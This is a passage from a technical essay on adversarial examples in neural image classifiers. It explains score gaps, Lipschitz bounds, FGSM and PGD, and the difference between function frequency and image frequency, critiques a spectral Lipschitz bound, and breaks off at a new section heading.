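# Why small input changes flip neural classifiers near decision boundaries, and what high-frequency components of the learned function have to do with it

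## Classifiers, decision boundaries and the two meanings of frequency

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture, as a list of pixel values, and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. It predicts the class with the highest score. Neural networks classify ordinary photographs well, but someone who knows the network can change its prediction by altering the picture so slightly that no person would notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the alteration an adversarial perturbation.

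The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then added a noise-like pattern that moved pixel values up or down by 0.007 in the network's units, which is the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image file. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the pattern alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

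Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had reported the effect a year earlier in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) credits them with the first demonstration in deep learning. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class, and they found a barely visible one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise was far less effective, which suggests that the direction of a change matters much more than its size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (blank) to 1 (full ink), chosen changes averaging about 0.058 per pixel reduced one small network's accuracy to zero, while Gaussian noise averaging 0.1 per pixel caused it no errors.

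### Scores, boundaries and distances

The score gap is the network's score for the predicted class minus its highest score for any other class. If "panda" scores 4.1, "gibbon" 3.6 and everything else less, the gap is 0.5. As the picture changes, the gap for "panda" rises and falls, and the prediction flips where the gap reaches zero. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the gap is zero.

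The distance to the boundary is the size of the smallest change that flips the prediction. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) calls this the "robustness radius". The size of a change is measured with a norm, and two norms are common. The L2 norm is the change's Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. A distance means very little unless its norm is stated, because the two norms can rank the same changes in opposite orders. For example, a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Moving each of them by 1/255 is an invisible change with an L2 size of about 1.5 and an L-infinity size of about 0.004. Turning one value from 0 to 1 has size 1 in both norms, so the invisible change is the larger of the two in L2 but 255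 times smaller in L-infinity.

A picture with only two pixels is enough to show the rest. Suppose the score gap is

$$g(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 2,$$

and the picture is $(0.5, 0.5)$, where the gap is 1.5. The input gradient is the direction and rate of the steepest change of the output as the input changes. Here it is $(3, 4)$, with length 5, so the fastest way down loses 5 units of gap per unit of L2 distance, and the boundary lies $1.5/5 = 0.3$ away. In L-infinity the best plan is to lower both pixels equally. The gap then falls by $3 + 4 = 7$ per unit, and the distance is $1.5/7$, or about 0.21.

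A classifier can be confident about an input that is close to a decision boundary. It labels the altered copy of the panda photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Yet the prediction must change somewhere on the straight line between the original and the copy, so the copy is within 0.007 of a boundary in L-infinity distance.

In the two-pixel example the slope is the same everywhere, but a network's slope varies from place to place. It is usually described using the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change, either over the whole input space or, in the local version, near a given point. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) describes the constant as a bound on the slope. With a constant of 7, an input change of 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.07. This applies to the network's scores but not to its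 label, because the label jumps from one class to another and, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes, a function that jumps cannot have a Lipschitz constant.

Dividing the score gap between two classes by the gap's Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary between them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) divides the score difference for each rival class by the local Lipschitz constant of that difference and takes the smallest result. If the gap is 2 and cannot change faster than 10 per unit of distance anywhere within 0.2 of the image, no change smaller than 0.2 flips the prediction.

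A small bound rules out flips, but a large one does not prove that any exist, as Szegedy and colleagues pointed out. They computed upper bounds on the constant of each layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, and got values between 2.75 and 11. The product of the eight bounds is roughly 790,000. A function with a large constant may be steep only in places far from a given image. Suppose the score gap is $+1$ on one side of a ramp 0.01 wide and $-1$ on the other. Its constant over the whole space is 200, but for an image half a unit from the ramp the local constant is zero, so small changes cannot flip its class. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) similarly describes the ideal robust classifier as nearly constant over large regions with sharp transitions between classes, and therefore prefers local constants to global ones.

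### How researchers find flips

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, takes one step. It starts from the loss $L$, the number that training drives down and that is high when the network gives the true class a low probability, and moves every pixel value by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises that loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big).$$

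With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, this single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test digits.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, recomputing the gradient after each one. If a step takes the picture further than $\varepsilon$ from the original, PGD moves it back to the nearest allowed picture. Attackers usually repeat the run from several random starting points within $\varepsilon$ of the original. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the method standard.

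A successful attack puts an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, because the boundary is no farther from the original input than the altered input is. A failed attack proves nothing by itself, because a better search might succeed. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which gives some reason to take PGD's failures seriously. They acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist that are hard for gradient methods to find.

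### Functions as sums of waves

The wave $\sin(2\pi \cdot 5t)$ goes up and down five times as $t$ runs from 0 to 1. Adding waves of different frequencies, heights and starting points produces more complicated curves, and Fourier analysis shows that nearly any function of practical interest on a bounded interval is such a sum, usually with infinitely many terms. The slow waves form the broad outline, and the fast ones add the wiggles and corners. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) built test curves by adding ten sine waves that oscillate 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 times over the unit interval, then trained networks to reproduce the curves.

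A classifier's score depends on thousands of pixel values instead of a single $t$, but the construction carries over. Each wave now has a direction as well as a frequency:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_j A_j \sin(2\pi\, \mathbf{k}_j \cdot \mathbf{x} + \varphi_j).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the whole picture, and $\mathbf{k}_j$ is a list of numbers with one entry per pixel value. The wave rises and falls as the picture moves along the direction of $\mathbf{k}_j$ and stays constant as it moves at right angles to it. The length of $\mathbf{k}_j$ is the number of oscillations per unit of L2 distance. If that length is 2, a move of 0.25 along the wave's direction takes it from a peak to a trough. (For a network whose score grows without limit far from the data, the sum needs a more careful definition, which Rahaman and colleagues supply. Nothing here turns on it.)

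This is function frequency: how many times the network's output oscillates per unit of distance travelled through the space of all possible pictures.

### Function frequency is not image frequency

In image processing, frequency usually refers instead to how fine the detail is within one picture, measured in cycles across the picture. A uniformly grey image contains only frequency zero, while a sharp edge or a fine texture contributes high frequencies. Function frequency, unlike this image frequency, describes how the score varies as the picture itself changes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, gave both definitions and warned readers that they meant only function frequency, which they called response frequency.

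A classifier's score can respond to high image frequencies without having any high function frequencies. Take grey pictures of 28 by 28 pixels and a checkerboard pattern $c$ with $+1$ on the black squares and $-1$ on the white ones, each square one pixel wide. Let the score be the average of $c_i x_i$ over all 784 pixels. This score responds to the finest detail that such a picture can hold and ignores overall brightness. But it is a linear function of the picture, so its gradient is the same everywhere, and adding a checkerboard of strength 0.1 always raises it by exactly 0.1. If the classifier switches class at a score of 0.05, adding this faint checkerboard to a plain grey picture flips the prediction, even though the function has no high-frequency components.

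In the reverse case, the score is $\sin(2\pi \cdot 50\, b)$, where $b$ is the picture's average brightness. This score depends only on the coarsest property of the image, but it oscillates fifty times between solid black and solid white. Brightening the whole picture by 0.01, fewer than three of a file's 255 grey steps, can take the score from a peak to a trough.

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) used this independence in *Spectral Bias in Practice* to set the two frequencies separately. They perturbed the training labels with a wave of function frequency $f$ along a direction in image space that was a striped pattern of image frequency $k$. For the same $f$, networks learned the wave more readily when the stripes were coarse than when they were fine. This experiment shows that the two frequencies interact in networks trained on natural images, although the interaction does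 not follow from their definitions.

The literature does not always distinguish the two meanings of frequency. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) sorts earlier studies into the same two kinds, but many titles and abstracts just say "high-frequency". *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) connects adversarial examples with high-frequency components, while *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) concludes that adversarial examples are neither a high- nor a low-frequency phenomenon. Both results concern image frequency, where high frequency means fine detail. As the checkerboard shows, neither establishes anything about function frequency.

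*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) shifts between the two meanings more subtly. It proposes blurring a network's feature maps (the image-like grids of numbers that its inner layers compute) on the grounds that this suppresses components that cause sharp local changes in the output. The blur acts on spatial detail, but the claimed benefit is about how fast the output varies with the input. The two may well be linked, but this needs evidence. Blurring the input to the checkerboard classifier, for example, would eliminate its sensitivity without removing any fast waves from the function, which has none.

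### The explanation under test

With these terms fixed, the explanation comes to three claims:

1. Trained networks contain fast-varying components. On top of the slow changes that separate the classes, the score gap has components of high function frequency.
2. These components bring the decision boundary close to images that would otherwise lie well away from it.
3. Training for smoothness takes these components out, and the sensitivity that disappears with them is sensitivity that the task does not need.

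The claim that fast-varying components exist is almost trivially true. Most image networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the function they compute consists of linear pieces joined at creases. A crease contains waves of every frequency, and Rahaman and colleagues proved that their strength decreases as the frequency $k$ grows, in some directions only as fast as $1/k^2$. These fast components matter only if they are large enough near real images for small input changes to flip the label. Spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn low function frequencies before high ones, gives some reason to doubt that they are.

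Xu and colleagues wrote that if a function has significant high frequencies, a small change to one pixel "might induce a large change of the output", and gave adversarial examples as an instance. The hedge is warranted because a ripple of height 0.01 on a score gap that otherwise stays near 2 cannot flip the classification. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier proposed a related idea, that adversarial examples occupy improbable "pockets" scattered so densely that nearly every test image has one close by, though they admitted that they did not know how common the pockets were. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the panda's misclassification to the opposite property, networks that behave too linearly.

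If smoothing made a classifier less sensitive, that would not show that its function had high-frequency components, because a penalty on slope also flattens a straight line. Whether the lost sensitivity was useful is a separate question. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) shows that if any two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a score can stay constant within a distance just short of $r$ of every image and still label all of them correctly, so the task does not require sensitivity at that scale. Training may not find such a function, however.

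Researchers disagree about whether a robust network should be simpler or more complex than an ordinary one. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues describe one camp that looks to limits on the function's slope to guarantee robustness and another that expects robust models to need more complexity. Mądry and colleagues take the second view because a boundary that stays some distance from every image may have to be much more complicated than one that only separates the classes. The two views are partly compatible, since a boundary can follow a complicated path between the classes while the score gap changes slowly around each image.

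## A calculation of how fast-varying components bring the boundary close

A ripple on the score gap can bring the decision boundary very close to some images and make almost no difference to others. A calculation along a single line through image space shows which images the ripple affects. The calculation starts from the usual estimate of the distance to the boundary, partly because the ripple can make that estimate very inaccurate.

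### The first-order distance

Let $g$ be the score gap, let $\mathbf{x}$ be a picture with $g(\mathbf{x}) > 0$, and let $\nabla g$ be the gap's input gradient. A small change $\boldsymbol\delta$ alters the gap by about $\nabla g(\mathbf{x}) \cdot \boldsymbol\delta$. The change reaches the boundary when it has used up the whole gap:

$$g(\mathbf{x}) + \nabla g(\mathbf{x}) \cdot \boldsymbol\delta = 0.$$

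The size of a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so $\boldsymbol\delta$ must have an L2 length of at least

$$d_1(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{g(\mathbf{x})}{\|\nabla g(\mathbf{x})\|_2},$$

and a change that points straight down the gradient needs no more than that. This is the first-order distance. The two-pixel classifier described earlier had a gap of 1.5 and a gradient of length 5, hence its distance of 0.3. Other norms change only the denominator. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) obtains the general version from Hölder's inequality, which puts the gradient's dual norm in place of its length. For L-infinity changes the dual norm is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which is why the same classifier gave 1.5/7.

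With more than two classes, each rival has its own gap and its own gradient. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) gives the distance for one pair of classes as the difference between their scores divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. The estimate for the picture is the smallest of these distances across all rivals. The class with the second-highest score is not always the closest. For example, a rival that is 0.5 behind on a gap with slope 1 is 0.5 away, while one that is 1.0 behind on a gap with slope 5 is 0.2 away.

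The formula is exact when the scores are linear. The boundary with each rival is then flat, and *DeepFool* (2015) shows that the smallest perturbation is the perpendicular from the picture to the nearest boundary. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the formula is also exact for it if the picture can move that far in every direction without leaving its linear region.

Otherwise it is an estimate, which can be too high or too low. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes that the smallest perturbation has no closed-form solution and that iterative solvers return upper bounds on the distance. One such solver repeatedly takes the first-order step from its current point. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) explains why this can end at a boundary point that is not the nearest one. In *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) instead worked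 on estimates of the L2 distance whose error they could bound.

How badly the formula fails depends on how quickly the slope changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, derived a correction for a loss that rises to a threshold, and it carries over to a score gap that falls to zero. Write $s$ for the length of the gradient and $\nu$ for the largest downward curvature, meaning the fastest rate at which the descent steepens as the picture moves. If the gap is close to quadratic near the picture, the distance to the boundary is at least

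$$\frac{s}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu g}{s^2}} - 1\right).$$

When $2\nu g/s^2$ is far below 1, this expression reduces to the first-order formula, $g/s$. When it is far above 1, the expression approaches $\sqrt{2g/\nu}$, which does not depend on the gradient. A point where the function curves sharply can therefore have a tiny gradient and still be very close to the boundary.

### A trend and a ripple

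Suppose that a picture moves a distance $t$ along a line on which the score gap is a falling trend of slope 0.5 plus a ripple of amplitude 0.3 and frequency 10 cycles per unit of distance:

$$g(t) = (0.2 - 0.5\,t) + 0.3\cos(2\pi \cdot 10\, t).$$

At $t = 0$ the trend is 0.2 and the ripple is at a crest, so the gap is 0.5. Without the ripple, the gap would reach zero at $t = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. With the ripple, the gap falls by about 0.625 over the first half-cycle, from $t = 0$ to $t = 0.05$. The ripple contributes 0.6 to that fall and the trend contributes 0.025. Solving $g(t) = 0$ gives a first crossing at $t \approx 0.035$.

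The ripple is flat at its crest, so the slope there is just the trend's 0.5, and the first-order formula gives a distance of $0.5/0.5 = 1$, about 28 times the true distance. The ripple even makes this picture look safer on the usual measures, because it raises the gap from 0.2 to 0.5 without changing the gradient. A cosine of amplitude 0.3 and frequency 10 has a curvature of $0.3 \times (20\pi)^2 \approx 1184$ at its crest, and correcting for this curvature gives a much better estimate of 0.029.

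A one-step attack can also fail here, even though the boundary is close. A step of 0.1 down the gradient carries the picture exactly one cycle, to the next crest, where the gap is still 0.45. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn more generally that small gradients can defeat gradient-based attacks while the network remains vulnerable to small changes.

The prediction flips back at $t \approx 0.066$, when the ripple rises again. A thin slab of the other class therefore lies between 0.035 and 0.066, with the original class on both sides. Moving the picture the opposite way, up the trend, also reaches such a slab, at a distance of about 0.038.

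For a picture at a crest where the trend is 2.0, the gap is 2.3, and the trend alone would put the boundary 4.0 away. The ripple can subtract at most 0.3, so the gap cannot reach zero until the trend has fallen to 0.3, which takes a move of at least $(2.0 - 0.3)/0.5 = 3.4$. The crossing is at about 3.44, so the ripple brings the boundary about 0.56 closer, but a small change still cannot flip this picture's label.

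| Starting point | Score gap | Boundary from trend alone | First-order formula | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crest, trend 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.035 |
| Quarter-cycle further on, trend 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.0097 | 0.0104 |
| Crest, trend 2.0 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 3.44 |

The starting point in the middle row is where the ripple falls fastest. The slope there is about 19.35 and stays near that value up to the boundary, so the first-order formula is accurate to within 7%. The formula failed at the crest because the gradient measured there differs from the slope along the rest of the path to the boundary.

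In general, if the trend at a picture is $T$, its slope is $m$ and the ripple's amplitude is $A$, then no change smaller than $(T - A)/m$ flips the prediction. If $T$ is below $A$, the ripple reaches a trough within one cycle down the trend, and the gap is negative at that trough. So the ripple creates a close boundary only where $T$ is below $A$. In this example, "near the boundary" therefore means within 0.6 of the place where the trend itself crosses zero. This cutoff is slightly approximate, since a trend of 0.31 needs to fall by only 0.01 before a trough can flip the prediction.

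The ripple's amplitude determines which pictures are exposed, and its frequency determines how close the boundary comes to them. At the crest where the trend is 0.2, a ripple of amplitude 0.3 puts the boundary 0.28 away at 1 cycle per unit, 0.035 away at 10, and 0.0036 away at 100. With an amplitude of 0.1, no frequency brings the boundary closer than 0.2.

The same argument applies to a real picture, which can move in thousands of directions. Let $T$ be the slow part of the gap, with Lipschitz constant $m$, and let $A$ be the most that the fast part can subtract. A move of length $d$ leaves a gap of at least $T - md - A$, so the distance to the boundary is again at least $(T - A)/m$, whichever way the waves point. In the example, a ripple at right angles to the trend would put the boundary at most about 0.037 from the crest. $A$ now covers all the waves together. A thousand waves of amplitude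 0.001 can add up to 1 where their crests coincide, so measuring them one at a time could miss a fast part large enough to flip a prediction.

In many dimensions, the steepest and most curved directions can also differ, and the curvature correction is tightest when they agree. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured this agreement for the loss of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The cosine of the angle between the two directions averaged 0.43 over 1,000 test pictures, against roughly 0.02 for two random directions. The researchers compared gradients at points a small but finite distance apart, because second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero everywhere except on the creases and so can't be used for such measurements.

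### A bound from frequencies and amplitudes

A single wave $A\sin(2\pi k t)$ has a greatest slope of $2\pi k A$. For the ripple that is $2\pi \times 10 \times 0.3 \approx 18.85$. A sum of waves can never be steeper than the sum of their greatest slopes, and Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, a doctoral thesis, proved the general form of this statement. If $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function $f$, then

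$$K \le \int 2\pi\, \|\boldsymbol\zeta\|\, |\hat f(\boldsymbol\zeta)|\, d\boldsymbol\zeta.$$

Here $\boldsymbol\zeta$ is a function frequency, with one entry per pixel value, and the Fourier transform $\hat f(\boldsymbol\zeta)$ gives the amplitude and starting point of the wave with that frequency. The formula uses an integral instead of a sum because the waves generally form a continuous range. Luo calls the integrand the spectral Lipschitz contribution of $\boldsymbol\zeta$.

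The proof takes four steps. Luo first writes the function as its waves added together:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \int \hat f(\boldsymbol\zeta)\, e^{2\pi i\, \boldsymbol\zeta \cdot \mathbf{x}}\, d\boldsymbol\zeta.$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\mathbf{x}$ multiplies each wave by $2\pi i \boldsymbol\zeta$, which gives high frequencies their extra weight. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, and the factor $e^{2\pi i\, \boldsymbol\zeta \cdot \mathbf{x}}$ always has size 1, so the length of the gradient at any $\mathbf{x}$ is at most the integral in the theorem. That integral does not depend on $\mathbf{x}$, so it also bounds the largest gradient length anywhere, which for a differentiable function is the Lipschitz constant.

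For the last integral to converge, the proof needs $\int \|\boldsymbol\zeta\|\,|\hat f|$ to be finite, a condition that Luo adds only in a later lemma. Luo justifies convergence here by the finite total of the amplitudes, $\int |\hat f| < \infty$, which is not enough because multiplying each amplitude by its frequency can make the total infinite. Where the frequency-weighted integral is infinite, the inequality still holds, but only trivially.

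The bound is older than the thesis. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied the quantity

$$C_f = \int \|\boldsymbol\omega\|\, |\hat f(\boldsymbol\omega)|\, d\boldsymbol\omega,$$

which is the same integral in angular frequency, $\boldsymbol\omega = 2\pi\boldsymbol\zeta$, so that the factor $2\pi$ disappears. Barron observed that a function with finite $C_f$ is continuously differentiable and that $i\boldsymbol\omega \hat f(\boldsymbol\omega)$ is the transform of its gradient. For functions of one variable he stated outright that the derivative never exceeds $C_f$. His purpose was different: he proved that a network with one layer of $n$ S-shaped units can approximate such a function inside a ball of radius $r$ with an average squared error of at most $(2rC_f)^2/n$. Textbook-style accounts such as *DL101 The Representation Capability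 of Neural Network Models* (2026) still present $C_f$ in that role. Luo's addition is to break the bound down by frequency and apply it to robustness.

Barron's treatment also covers sums of separate waves, for which the integral becomes $\sum_j 2\pi \|\mathbf{k}_j\|\,|A_j|$, and it allows a linear trend on any bounded region. In the ripple example the bound is $18.85 + 0.5 = 19.35$, which is also the true constant. Dividing the score gap by this bound gives a guaranteed minimum distance to the boundary. At the crest with trend 0.2, the guaranteed distance is $0.5/19.35 \approx 0.026$, close to the actual 0.035. At the crest with trend 2.0, it is 0.12, but the boundary is 3.44 away. The steepness is the same in both places, so a calculation that uses only steepness cannot show that the first picture is much closer to the boundary than the second.

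### The Gaussian example and a test with ten waves

Luo works through one case in full, the bell-shaped function $f(x_1, x_2) = e^{-a(x_1^2 + x_2^2)}$. At a distance $r$ from the centre the length of its gradient is $2are^{-ar^2}$. This is largest at $r = 1/\sqrt{2a}$, and its value there is the true Lipschitz constant:

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{2a}{e}} \approx 0.86\sqrt{a}.$$

The transform is another bell, $\hat f(\boldsymbol\zeta) = \frac{\pi}{a}\, e^{-\pi^2 \|\boldsymbol\zeta\|^2/a}$. Putting it into the bound and integrating over all directions gives

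$$\frac{2\pi^2}{a} \cdot 2\pi \int_0^\infty r^2 e^{-\pi^2 r^2/a}\, dr = \sqrt{\pi a} \approx 1.77\sqrt{a}.$$

(The thesis misprints this as $\sqrt{a}$ in the statement of the proposition. The proof has it right. The misprint is easy to miss, because $\sqrt{a}$ is also larger than the true constant.)

So the bound is about twice the true value here, because the steepest slopes of the waves that make up the bell never all combine at one point. The waves all crest at the bell's centre, where each has zero slope. Away from the centre, they are out of step and point in different directions.

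The thesis also contains a numerical test of the bound. Luo added ten waves $a_n \sin(2\pi\omega_n x)$ with random amplitudes between 0.1 and 1 and random frequencies between 0.1 and 5, repeated this for three random seeds, and found that the bound and the true constant agree closely. The construction guarantees this agreement, which Luo takes as support for the decomposition. Because every amplitude is positive, every wave rises most steeply at $x = 0$, so the slope of the sum there is exactly $\sum_n 2\pi\omega_n a_n$, which is the bound. Waves with random phases would have made a harder test.

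### Where the bound is loose, infinite or beside the point

The bound gets looser as the number of dimensions grows. For a hundred waves of amplitude 0.003 and frequency 10 in mutually perpendicular directions, the bound adds the slopes and gives 18.85, the same as for the single ripple of amplitude 0.3. But perpendicular slopes combine by the Pythagorean theorem, so the true constant is only $\sqrt{100} \times 0.1885 \approx 1.9$. The boundary is also farther away, because a picture must move 0.5 to take all hundred waves from crest to trough, compared with 0.05 for the single ripple.

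$C_f$ also overestimates the true constant for the bell-shaped function $e^{-\|\mathbf{x}\|^2/2}$. The true constant is about 0.61 in any number of dimensions $d$, while $C_f$ is at most $\sqrt{d}$ by Barron's calculation and close to that when $d$ is large. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, roughly 640 times the true constant. Barron counts this among the good cases and warns that $C_f$ is often exponentially large in $d$.

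Other waves cannot fully cancel the steepness that a strong wave adds to a function. If a function repeats over a box and contains the wave $A\sin(2\pi\, \mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \varphi)$, multiplying its slope along $\mathbf{k}$ by the matching cosine and averaging over the box gives half of $2\pi\|\mathbf{k}\|A$, because every other wave averages to zero. That average cannot exceed the function's maximum slope $K$ times the average size of a cosine, which is $2/\pi$. Hence $K$ is at least $\pi/4$, or about 79%, of $2\pi\|\mathbf{k}\|A$. Whatever other frequencies a network adds to the ripple in the example, its score must have a slope of at least 14.8 somewhere, though that may be far from any photograph.

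The theorem does not cover ReLU networks. *On the ability of neural nets to express distributions* (2017) proves that Barron's quantity is finite only for functions with a continuous gradient, and the gradient of a ReLU network jumps at every crease. For example, three ReLU units can produce a tent-shaped function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 with slope $+1$ and falls back to 0 with slope $-1$. Its Lipschitz constant is 1. The amplitudes of its frequency components shrink like $1/\zeta^2$, so their total is finite. Barron's quantity integrates the amplitudes multiplied by frequency, which shrink only like $1/\zeta$, so it grows by about 1.5 for every tenfold increase in the highest frequency included, without limit.

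Scores that grow without limit on unbounded space also lack an integrable transform. Restricting the score to a bounded region, as Barron does for linear functions, removes the growth but leaves the creases. Averaging the score over Gaussian noise would smooth the creases. Luo nevertheless plots the spectral contributions of a three-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST, along one direction and with a transform estimated from data samples. The plot may be a useful description of that network, but the theorem gives no bound for it.

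Apart from how tight the bound is, its implication runs in the wrong direction for the explanation under test. It shows that a function with little high-frequency content cannot be steep, and so that a picture with a large score gap is safe. Luo remarks that large amplitudes at high frequencies lead to a larger Lipschitz constant and potentially to less robust behaviour, but an upper bound cannot establish that. The lower bound of 79% supports the claim about the constant, for a single strong wave. The claim about robustness depends on how large the trend is near actual images, which neither bound includes.

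Each ripple's contribution to the bound also depends only on the product of its amplitude and frequency. A ripple of amplitude 0.0003 with 10,000 cycles per unit contributes 18.85, the same as the ripple in the example. But when the trend has slope 0.5, this smaller ripple can create close boundaries only within 0.0006 of the place where the trend crosses zero, instead of within 0.6. A large spectral contribution could come from either kind of ripple, but only the one with the larger amplitude would affect most images.

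### A lemma that mixes up the two frequencies

Luo tries to extend the theorem from the function to the picture. In the lemma, a filter removes a small band of frequencies around $\boldsymbol\zeta$ from a picture $\mathbf{x}$, changing the picture by $\Delta\mathbf{x}$, with L2 norm $\varepsilon$. According to the lemma, the score then changes by at most roughly $\varepsilon$ times the largest value of $2\pi\|\boldsymbol\omega\|\,|\hat f(\boldsymbol\omega)|$ in the same band, times the square root of the band's volume. If this were right, a network's response to fine detail in photographs would depend on the high-frequency components of its score.

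The two bands refer to different kinds of frequency, though. The filter works on image frequency, which is given by two numbers, the cycles across the picture and the cycles down it. The transform $\hat f$ depends on function frequency, which for a CIFAR-10 picture is a list of 3,072 numbers.

The slip is in one line of the proof. Luo correctly approximates the change in score by the dot product $\nabla f \cdot \Delta\mathbf{x}$, with the gradient taken at one particular picture. That gradient is a list of pixel values, like a picture, so we can use Parseval's identity to compute the dot product from frequencies instead of pixels. This requires the image frequencies of the gradient at that picture, but Luo uses $2\pi i \boldsymbol\omega \hat f(\boldsymbol\omega)$, which is the transform of the gradient as it varies over all possible pictures.

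The checkerboard classifier shows that the step fails. Its gradient picture is a checkerboard, and filtering that pattern out of a picture that contains it at strength 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1. Because the score is linear and has no fast waves, the lemma would predict a change of about zero. (Strictly, a linear score does not satisfy the lemma's conditions. A score that is linear over all real pictures and fades very gradually to zero far outside them does, and gives the same result.)

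Luo checks the lemma on the two-variable bell, but the check repeats the mistake. It writes the change in score as an integral over only the score function's waves whose frequencies lie in the removed band, although a change to the picture shifts its position relative to every wave in the function. Even then, the check succeeds only for bands with a radius below about 0.56, a restriction missing from the lemma. Luo's corollary about how much information a classifier loses when a filter removes a band relies on the lemma, so it has the same error.

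The score changes by at most $K\varepsilon$, whichever band the filter removes. One can find out whether a network responds to fine detail near a particular picture by computing the image frequencies of its gradient there, which does not require $\hat f$. Luo's experiments with filtered photographs also vary image frequency, so any link they reveal between image frequency and a network's steepness is an empirical finding that the theorem does not predict.

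## Theorems and arguments in which no high frequency is needed

The score of the checkerboard classifier described earlier has no high-frequency components, yet adding a faint pattern to the input can flip its prediction. Several theories of adversarial examples start from such classifiers. Their explanations of why the boundary is close differ mostly over the direction of the gradient.

### Many small changes that add up

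*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes flips to linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces. If a linear score has $n$ inputs and its weights have an average magnitude of $m$, moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The L-infinity size of the change is $\varepsilon$ for any $n$, but its effect on the score grows in proportion to $n$.

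A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose a linear classifier's weights are all $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, and every pixel value changes by 8/255. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the score shifts by $3072 \times 0.01 \times 0.0314 \approx 0.96$. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is $\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times 0.0314 \approx 0.017$. The first shift is about 55 times larger, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs. A picture with a score gap of 0.5 would flip under the aligned change and practically never under the random one.

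For a linear classifier, FGSM finds exactly the most damaging change of a given L-infinity size. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied it with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ to a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rose from 1.6% to 99%. A linear classifier for all ten digits misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of CIFAR-10 test pictures at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ (the pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.5), with 96.6% confidence. The changes to the digits are easy to see, but people can still read them because MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink.

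The success of a single step also bears on the ripple explanation, since the ripple in the earlier example created only a thin slab of the other class. Goodfellow and colleagues moved one test digit, a 4, along the FGSM direction and plotted all ten scores. The scores were visibly piecewise linear, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of $\varepsilon$. This fits a steady slope much better than a strong ripple, but the plot covers only one digit and would miss any alternation finer than the spacing of its points.

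If networks are close to linear, different networks trained on the same data should also learn similar weights and make similar mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of digits to fool a deep network, then gave the same images to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they assigned the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and a network of radial units, which respond only near particular points, the figure was 54.3%.

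*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation more literally, by checking whether a picture and its FGSM version lie in the same linear region of a ReLU network. They did not, and the line between them crossed significantly more region boundaries than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation, but it falsifies only the strict version. The argument still holds if the crossings change the gradient only slightly, however many there are, and counting them does not measure that change.

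### Dimension is not enough

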